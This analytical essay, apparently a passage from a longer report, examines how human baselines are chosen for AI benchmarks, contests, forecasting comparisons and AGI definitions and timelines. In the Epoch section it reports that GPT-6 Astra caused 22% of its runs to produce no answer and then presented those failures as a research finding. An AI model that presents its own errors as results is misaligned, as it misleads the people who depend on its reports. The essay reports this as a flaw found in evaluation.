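The Remote Labor Index counts ties as successes for the AI, so two equally good professionals would each score more than 50% against the other. If they tied on 30% of projects and split the rest evenly, each would score 35% + 30% = 65%. When a share *t* of projects are ties, parity is a score of (1 + *t*)/2. Nobody knows where parity lies on this index, because no second professional did the projects. Having one redo even 50 of them would give a human score on the same scale as the AI's.

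The professionals were not a random sample either. Freelancers sold examples of their past work, and Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects with a finished product that met their criteria. The index therefore leaves out jobs that freelancers abandoned or did badly, much as METR leaves out failed attempts. An AI would probably have a higher rate if it were compared with everything that clients receive from freelancers.

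OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, makes a similar comparison on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience produced the human versions, and graders judged the results without knowing which were the AI's. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the tasks. Since that figure includes ties, the professionals won more than half outright. "Nearly level with experts" would be an accurate description of the wins and ties combined, but it would overstate the AI's performance if many of those were ties.

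### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, the research group that ran the mathematics contest described earlier, judges AI's office work by the criteria it applies to its own staff, rather than against a sample of people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

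In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A colleague would have to find a mistake like that and redo the analysis, so a person who handed in such a report would have done less than two thirds of the job.

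The November results were similar for OpenAI and better for Anthropic. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, so their work on that task met one of the employer's two human standards but not the other.

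Epoch's 100% is a requirement that employees probably don't always meet at the first attempt, and it doesn't measure how often they do. To place the AI at a percentile of Epoch's staff, the evaluators would need to grade several employees' first drafts the same way as the AI's, preferably without knowing who wrote them. The requirement is more useful than the percentile for deciding whether to hand over a task.

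The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks were kept. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators always drop the tasks AI can do, the results will show AI failing every remaining task even as it improves.

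In its November update, METR similarly used its own staff's judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Only the second result directly compares models with people, so we don't know how many designs by human researchers METR's staff would have considered useful.

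### "Humans can do this" is not a score of 100%

A 2026 chart by Margondai and colleagues shows several kinds of human baseline side by side. The upper part shows tests on which AI has passed experts, and the lower part those on which people still had an advantage. The table gives the human and AI figures that the paper cites for each test. Most of the AI results are from 2023 to 2025 and are now out of date.

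| Test | Human figure | What it measures | AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard diagnosis cases | 20% | Average of 21 generalists without search | 80% to 85.5% |
| GPQA | 65% | Average of experts in each field | 87.7% |
| GAIA (everyday questions that need several steps) | 92% | Score of human respondents | 15% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 62% | Successful human attempts | under 5% |
| TheAgentCompany (office tasks) | 100% | Assumption that people can do the tasks | about 30% |
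| Household tasks for robots | 100% | Assumption that people can do the tasks | 12% |

The last two human figures are 100% because, according to a note under the chart, the tasks were designed for people to perform routinely. They are not test results. The note also rightly says not to compare scores across rows, but the same problem exists within a row. On the office tasks, the AI figure is how often an agent completed a task under test conditions, while the human figure means only that people can do such work.

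People often fail at tasks they are able to do. GAIA's questions were meant to be simple for people, but people got 8% of them wrong. The ARC-AGI-2 testers failed more than a third of their attempts, and METR's skilled contractors failed nearly half of the longer tasks in the original study. The 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany involve browsing, coding and messaging simulated colleagues, and there is no reason to think a real employee would complete all of them under the same conditions.

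Suppose a typical employee would complete 75% of the tasks. An agent that completed 30% would then be at two fifths of the human level, but a chart with the human bar at 100% would put it at less than a third. This difference matters more as AI improves. An agent that completed 80% would have overtaken the typical employee, while the same chart would still show people 20 points ahead.

Setting the bar at 100% can be right when failure is unacceptable. For example, a household robot should not drop plates as often as a careless person does. In such cases, the 100% is a requirement, like Epoch AI's, and should be labeled "required" instead of "human".

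### Should AI be tested with people instead?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that contests between people and AI are the wrong basis for evaluation. Benchmarks steer research, they say, so if success means beating a person who works alone, developers will build systems that replace people, which can eliminate jobs and lower wages. They would rather measure how much more a person achieves with the AI's help, which would give an AI more credit for asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They also cite research in which making an AI more accurate on its own reduced the performance of the human-AI team, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

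This is a good objection to treating solo contests as the only measure of progress, because most people who use AI at work read its output, correct it and combine it with their own. None of the six evaluations in the table measures how well that goes.

Some decisions, however, depend on how well AI can replace people. A company that plans to let AI answer customers without supervision needs to know how the AI's answers compare with those of the staff it would replace. Kulveit and colleagues accept this. They would keep solo tests for basic screening, because these are fast and cheap, and they say that self-driving cars need them. Tests with real participants would come later, mainly for systems close to release.

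Assessing risk requires testing AI both alone and with people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that someone who misuses AI to build a weapon is also part of a human-AI team, so testing the AI alone could greatly underestimate the danger. Similarly, the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the virology test measures relevant knowledge but not whether anyone could carry out an attack. To measure that, researchers would compare people who have the AI with similar people who don't. Comparing the AI alone with experts is still informative, because an AI that knows less than a beginner has little to teach them. Solo tests are also the way to assess the risk that an AI will act without a human partner.

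Tests of human-AI teams also need a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues propose a trial on real software problems with four conditions: a developer alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two working separately and passing the work back and forth. The first two are needed because, as Margondai and colleagues note, simply combining a person with an AI often gives a worse result than the stronger of the two achieves alone. If the developer solves 40% of the problems, the AI 70% and the pair 60%, the pair does better than the developer alone but worse than the AI alone.

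In the trial, the AI would probably appear to help beginners a great deal, but it might help the software's maintainers little or slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues add that participants also differ in their skill at working with AI, and suggest that researchers start by finding a way to measure that skill.

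## How long does AI take to pass from ordinary to best human performance?

An improving AI matches the median person before it matches the best, so the date at which AI reaches "human level" depends on the baseline. The choice of baseline hardly matters if AI takes only a few months to get from median to best, but if it takes decades, people who use the best performer as their baseline will announce human-level AI decades after people who use the median.

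If AI improves at a steady pace, the delay is a simple division:

delay = difference between the two baselines / AI's gain per year

In the earlier example of a profession of 10,000 people, the best member is about 3.85 standard deviations above the median, and the 90th percentile is 1.28 above it. The delay then depends on how fast AI improves:

| AI's gain per year | From the median to the 90th percentile | From the median to the best of 10,000 |
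|---|---|---|
| 3 SD | 5 months | 15 months |
| 1 SD | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.1 SD | 13 years | 39 years |

Researchers rarely know AI's pace in standard deviations, so most of the evidence consists of dates on which AI passed particular people.

### Six histories

AI Impacts (2020) published a series of short histories of tasks on which AI had crossed at least part of the human range.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
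|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 and before 1961 | Better than the best players, 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than the best player, 2017 | over 30 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |
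| ImageNet picture recognition | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

In chess, which has the clearest scale, AI took about 49 years to go from a beginner's level to above the best human's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start to 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, and the end to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest-rated person stood at 2851. The average gain over that period was about 43 points a year. Progress continued at a similar rate after programs passed the best human, with the top rating rising about 47 points a year to reach 3558 by 2020. The starting rating is doubtful, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source.

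The early evidence is also thin for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the first programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. Crossing the human range could have taken anywhere from 30 years to 49, the latter counted from the first Go program in 1968. The end point is firmer, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017, and a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Under the usual rating model, the odds multiply. Even if the May version could beat Ke in only one game out of eight (odds of 1 to 7), the October version's odds of about 8 to 1 against the May version would make it a slight favourite against Ke.

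AI cannot improve at draughts once it plays perfectly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates perfect play to 2007, 13 years after AI passed the best human players.

The StarCraft history ends in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional but not the best player. He seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship series. Korzekwa (2020) labels this end point "superhuman" in a table but explains that the match suggests only a high professional level. The history also starts with the original StarCraft and ends with its sequel.

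Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* uses the average of 14 ophthalmologists as the expert standard. They caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The first program, from 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%. Google's program of late 2016 caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about the same as the eight ophthalmologists in Google's comparison. Johnson describes the interval as about ten years, although the dates are twenty years apart. The interval covers only a small range of performance, close to the level of a typical specialist.

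### The seven people behind the ImageNet figures

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, a program made five guesses at what each photograph showed and was counted right if any of them matched the label. The contest's lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, and another program reached 4.5% in 2015.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares these rates with those of two very small groups. For the untrained level, its researchers and a few of their friends, five people in all, did the task with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The trained level is the error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on several hundred pictures, which was 5.1% on 1,500 pictures.

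The three-year interval is therefore based on the median of five people and the better of two. Even if the five had been a random sample, their median could plausibly have fallen anywhere from the 15th to the 85th percentile of untrained people. The 2012 program beat the median of the five but not the best of them, so using the best untrained person as the baseline would make the interval shorter than three years.

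The end point is also uncertain. The annotator's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 pictures, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the program's 4.5% in 2015 was not clearly better. The program's rate also came from a different set of pictures. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows what a highly talented and well-trained person could achieve, because hardly anyone practises this task. ImageNet therefore shows that AI improved quickly from the level of casual volunteers to that of one careful annotator, who may not match the best possible human performance.

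### Two olympiads in three summers

Recent contests provide much better human samples. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth seven points each, for teams of up to six school pupils per country. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the medal rule: normally no more than half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1 : 2 : 3. Gold therefore goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, which puts the threshold at about the 92nd percentile. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the equivalent contest in programming, uses similar fractions. In either contest, first place or a perfect score is the sample maximum.

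| | Mathematics: best AI result | Programming: best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 points of 42, one below the gold line | 49th percentile, just short of bronze |
| 2025 | 35 points, exactly on the gold line | 98th percentile, behind five of 330 contestants |
| 2026 | 42 points, level with the top seven of 666 contestants | 535.4 points of 600; the best contestant had 498.27 |

In programming contests, AI went from performing like the median contestant to outperforming the best one in two years. OpenAI's systems achieved the first two results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Nvidia's system achieved the third. Nvidia researchers ran it during the August 2026 olympiad under the contestants' time and submission limits, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*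 (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

The scores of such systems depend heavily on the number of attempts. Contestants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem. In each of five rounds, Nvidia's system writes up to 200 candidates, submits ten and learns from the scores. On the 2025 problems, a general version of the system averaged 304 points with a single solution per problem, far below the gold-medal threshold of 438, and 502 with the full procedure.

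In mathematics, AI had already passed the median contestant at the first of these three olympiads, in 2024. About half the contestants receive medals, so the median is close to the bronze line, which was 16 points that year. Google DeepMind scored 28, but not under the same conditions as the contestants. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the 2024 systems needed two to three days of computation and experts to translate the problems, while the 2025 system read the original text and kept to the contest's time limit. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the first perfect scores by AI came in July 2026, from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

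AI's progress was less regular than the steady rise of seven points a year suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the six problems in 2025 were easy or medium by olympiad standards, and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five. None of those was as hard as the hardest problem that Google's silver-medal system had solved a year earlier, so the gold medals were mainly evidence of greater reliability. The score needed for gold also varies with the problems. It fell from 35 in 2025, according to the olympiad's official results table, to 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), a drop almost as large as AI's yearly gain.

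Olympiad contestants are still at school, so the best of them are not the best mathematicians or programmers alive. AtCoder invites 12 of the world's strongest competitive programmers to each of the two divisions of its World Tour Finals in Japan. In 2025 OpenAI's system came second in the division for open-ended optimisation, but its models were not good enough to enter the division for exact algorithms, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Between the 2025 and 2026 finals, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular optimisation contests against 804 people. In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions of the finals. In the algorithm division the best human scored 4,300 points and the system scored 8,300, which is the total available according to the point values in AtCoder's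 *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026).

### Forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute uses ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, to compare AI with the general public and with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

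In 2024 the median public forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it ranked 22nd a year later. The superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Model scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and they projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

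In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems, including the leading one, from the company Cassi AI. On this evidence, AI took at most about two years to get from the public's level to the superforecasters'. The superforecaster baseline is the group's median forecast, so the result doesn't show that AI has matched the best individual superforecaster.

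Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone with little chance to update, although research shows that teams do better. The institute also lists the age of the human data as a caveat. The two groups never answered the same questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

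Some models may also have copied market forecasts. About half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and systems on the main leaderboard may see the current market forecast. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those forecasts. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August 2026 reliably beat the market price they were shown. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions mostly by copying the price.

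Professionals kept their lead for longer on Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs its own contests between people and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the bots' scores relative to Metaculus's professional forecasters, where a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. These scores are too uncertain to conclude that the gap widened, but there is no sign that it was closing over that year.

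In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The cup had only about fifty questions, so luck played a large part. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer cup.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the same blog post, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and people are already close to that limit. If they are right, AI will match the best professional forecasters at almost the same time as typical ones, and then level off.

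### Have crossings become faster?

AI's two years at the informatics olympiad and 49 years at chess are measured from different starting points. The chess interval starts at the level of a complete beginner, while the olympiad interval starts at the level of the median contestant, who had already qualified for a national team. AI Impacts puts the average chess player at 1500 Elo and professional level at 2200. At chess's average pace of 43 points a year, AI would have taken about 33 years to reach the best human level from the average player's, and 16 years from professional level. The 16-year figure is the fairer comparison with the olympiad, and it is still eight times as long.

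Selection is a more serious problem, because only completed crossings can be timed. Suppose that crossings have always taken 2, 10 or 30 years, equally often. In 2026, a list of completed crossings would include all three kinds among those that began in 1990, but only the two-year kind among those that began in 2022, because the others would still be under way. Crossings would appear to have become much faster even though nothing had changed. A fair test would choose the tasks in advance and count the unfinished crossings too.

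The recent crossings from ordinary to best human performance are also not independent. OpenAI has said it did not train its systems specifically for each competition, so one advance in general reasoning could explain success in both mathematics and programming. Both subjects have problems with definite answers or proofs that experts can check, which makes them easier to train on than most work. An earlier crossing, on the ImageNet image recognition test, was also short. It took three years and ended in 2015, before AI had beaten the best Go player.

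In contest mathematics and programming, AI now passes through the upper part of the human range in a few years at most, so measuring it against a champion instead of a median contestant delays the date of "human level" by no more than that. In software work the delay may be even shorter. METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every four months since March 2025, so if the baseline engineers worked twice as fast, AI would reach a given horizon about four months later.

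The delay is longer where AI's progress slowed after it passed an ordinary player. In the Atari games, agents overtook the games tester in 2020 but on average still fell short of the world records five years later.

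## Which people do definitions and forecasts of AGI refer to?

Chess programs and Atari agents are compared with people on one skill at a time, but an AGI has to match people at many tasks. Anyone who defines AGI must therefore choose which people it has to match at each task and decide how many tasks count. Researchers have chosen standards ranging from a high-school graduate to the best specialist in every field, and forecasters have estimated when AI will meet several of them.

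### Skilled adults

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by generality, meaning how many kinds of task they can do, and by performance. The performance scale has five levels for AI:

| Level | Human standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
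| 4. Virtuoso (or exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Levels of AGI" compares AI with unskilled people at level 1 and with people who have the relevant skill at levels 2 to 4. Morris and colleagues don't specify how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. For English writing they include anyone literate and fluent, but for drawing the group could be everyone who sketches or only working illustrators. If the skilled group is the top 5% of all adults at a task, its median member is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults, and someone at the group's 90th percentile is at the 99.5th.

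Morris and colleagues don't always limit their own comparisons to skilled people. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "expert" because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. This compares it with people in general, and doing better than most of them only requires passing the 50th percentile.

A general system gets the rating it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. To be a "competent AGI", it would have to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming, and so on for most cognitive tasks, which few individuals could do.

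The list of tasks doesn't exist yet. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on it, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "emerging AGI". Models have improved a lot since then, but nobody can show which level they have reached without an agreed list.

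Morris and colleagues also placed older definitions on their scale. They put the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", at level 4, the 99th percentile. The charter doesn't specify which humans, and a reader who took "humans" to mean the median worker would put the same definition at level 2.

### Ten faculties and a representative sample

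In March 2026, Burnell, Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to measure progress towards AGI. They divide thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, they would find where the AI's score falls in the distribution of human scores.

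They want to sample people widely, but they also want the results to predict how an AI will cope with real situations. Many of those situations require knowledge and abilities that people fully develop only as adults, usually through formal education, so they limit the sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma.

According to the paper, an AI that scores above the sample median on all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. The paper does not require an AI to reach the sample maximum, because the uncertainty in that maximum is hard to quantify.

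The 99th percentile is much more reliable than the maximum only in a large sample. With 100 people, it is roughly the best or second-best score, and so nearly as noisy as the maximum. If 1,000 people's scores follow a bell curve, its sampling error is about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for the maximum. Even then, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

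Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available for the framework, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also leave open how to combine results from several tests into one score for each faculty.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores the AI on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. Each ability's share is divided among its parts. General knowledge, for example, is made up of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each.

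*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper's website lists no scores for later models.

GPT-5's 57% is the share of available points it earned, not a percentile, so it doesn't show how many educated adults would score lower. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing AGI benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance, and they cite this one as an example. Without such a comparison, nobody knows whether a typical well-educated adult would score 100%, 90% or 70%.

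Hendrycks and colleagues intend to cover abilities common among educated people, and explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. But getting full marks, as they require, would take some of that combined knowledge. Their sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a pose with the weight on one leg, in ancient sculpture. Many educated adults could answer one of these, but far fewer could answer all three. If 90% of educated adults had each of the ten abilities, and the abilities were independent of each other, only about 35% would have all ten (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

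At any total score below 100%, high marks for some abilities can make up for low marks for others. An AI with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90%, although it couldn't remember the next day what a colleague had taught it.

### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues' second profile, above the median on all ten faculties, sounds like a description of a slightly better than average person. Such people are rarer than that. By definition, half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, so that a person's memory gave no clue to their reasoning, the share above the median on all ten would be:

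(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024

A sample of 1,000 people would contain about one such person on average. About two thirds of the sample would be above the median on four to six faculties and below it on the rest.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Burnell and colleagues note that the ten faculties they list overlap and build on one another. Suppose each of a person's scores is the sum of a general part *G*, which is the same for all ten faculties, and a specific part *S*, which differs for each. If all the parts follow the same bell curve around zero, the correlation between any two faculties is 0.5.

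A person is above the median on a faculty if *G* + *S* is above zero, or equivalently if *G* is greater than −*S*. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −*S* is another random draw from the same curve. The person is above the median on all ten faculties only if *G* is the largest of eleven independent draws, which has a 1 in 11 chance.

For any other correlation *ρ* and any threshold *t*, in standard deviations above the mean, the share of people who pass on all ten is:

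∫ φ(*g*) Φ((√*ρ* *g* − *t*)/√(1 − *ρ*))<sup>10</sup> d*g*

The integral averages over all levels *g* of general ability, with φ and Φ the height and area of the bell curve as before. It gives these results:

| Correlation between faculties | Above the median on all ten | Above the 90th percentile on all ten | Above the 99th percentile on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
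| 0.3 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 14 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 106,000 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 117 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten measures is much more common when the scores are correlated, but it is still far rarer than one person in a hundred unless the correlation is nearly perfect. With a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 100,000 does so, and a sample of 1,000 people would almost certainly include none.

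Burnell and colleagues write that an AI above the median on every faculty can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half it beats at memory is not the same half it beats at reasoning. If the AI were exactly at the median on all ten faculties, and the correlation between any two were 0.5, it would beat only one person in 11 on every faculty, and one in 11 would beat it on every faculty. It would beat the other nine on some faculties and lose to them on others.

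### Definitions that most people would fail

Some proposed tests of AGI are so hard that most people would fail them. As Morris and colleagues recount, Gary Marcus suggested five tasks in 2022, including writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million.

Critics object that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that almost nobody meets must be measuring something else. "Anything a human can do" includes everything Einstein could do, though it sounds like an ordinary standard. The critics also worry that if AGI means matching geniuses, it can seem far away even when AI already does most of what an average person does, and the public may be slow to notice.

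Defenders of demanding definitions reply that people with rare abilities do humanity's most important work, such as scientific discovery. Writers have also used "AGI" for years in warnings about machines powerful enough to threaten humanity. Calling a system of average ability "AGI" would mislead readers who know the term from those warnings.

The reply is a good reason to track a high standard, but not to call it "general intelligence" or "human level". A name such as "top-expert level" would serve the same purpose and make clear which people it refers to.

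Another option is to compare AI with the median person *after suitable training*. Most people have never learned chess, so the median person would score close to zero, and a program that barely knows the rules could match that. After a few weeks of lessons, the median person's score would be a meaningful basis for comparison.

### A strong professional in every occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its panel of AI experts and superforecasters estimated when a commercially available AI would meet two conditions:

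- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median panellist in each group thought 80% likely.

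Without the assumption, the dates would be later. Experts who made it gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

No human could meet the institute's standard, because the AI has to beat a strong accountant at accounting, a strong lawyer at law, and so on. The date depends on whichever occupation it masters last. Within each occupation, however, the standard is the 90th percentile, which is well below the best. In a profession of 10,000 people, 1,000 are above that level, and if skill is normally distributed, the best of them would be about 2.6 standard deviations above it. Yet a footnote in the same article describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority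 of non-physical work tasks.

### The best humans and the median professional

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts more specific milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines them by comparison with particular people:

| Milestone | Human standard |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The entire coding staff of a leading AI project, which it can replace |
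| Superhuman AI researcher | The project's best researcher, whom it matches at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Top human experts, whom it at least matches at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | The best humans, whom it exceeds by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

"Superhuman" is a weaker term here than on Morris and colleagues' scale, because the AI researcher only has to match the best person in one project rather than beat everyone alive.

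The definition of superintelligence uses standard deviations (SD). If the best human is *b* SD above the median professional, a superintelligence must be 2*b* SD above the best human, or 3*b* above the median. In the profession of 10,000, where *b* is about 3.85, that is about 11.6 SD above the median. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10<sup>30</sup> would be that good.

No such person has ever lived, so the AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited population produced by the same process as real people, as if drawn from parallel Earths. It then converts the AI's percentile in this population into standard deviations. This makes the definition precise, but nobody could use it directly to test a system.

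The "median professional" is imaginary too. A footnote defines this as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, an American university admissions test, had professional training for the task. Without this definition, the standard would depend on each profession's size and the ability of its members. Real surgeons, for example, have gone through years of selection. The median SAT-taker with surgical training would probably be further behind the best surgeon than the median real surgeon is, which would make the standard for superintelligence higher.

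The best human's level is still the maximum of a sample, so it depends partly on chance, and the rule triples that variation. The AI Futures Project has a matching milestone for research alone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", which is measured against the staff of one AI project. With 100 researchers, the milestone would be about 7.5 SD above the median, with a sampling error of 1.3 SD. With 1,000 researchers, it would rise to about 9.7 SD, even though the typical researcher would be no better.

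The gap between the median and best researchers also affects the forecasts, because it is one input to the model's estimate of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that an experiment chosen by the best researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. Their individual estimates are 4, 4 and 4.35. These are largely guesses, though partly informed by an evaluation of research judgement.

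Forecasters who agree on a milestone can still disagree widely about its date. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

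### When can two dates be compared?

Labels such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't reliably show which milestone a forecast refers to. In the graphs of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, "AGI" means TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the November forecast and calls TED-AI "superintelligence", a word the AI Futures Project reserves for a much higher milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also uses "superintelligence" for an AI that can automate only AI research.

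Tadepalli's first argument shows why the difference matters. METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, so it is relevant to the superhuman AI researcher. It doesn't show how soon after that milestone AI would match top experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect.

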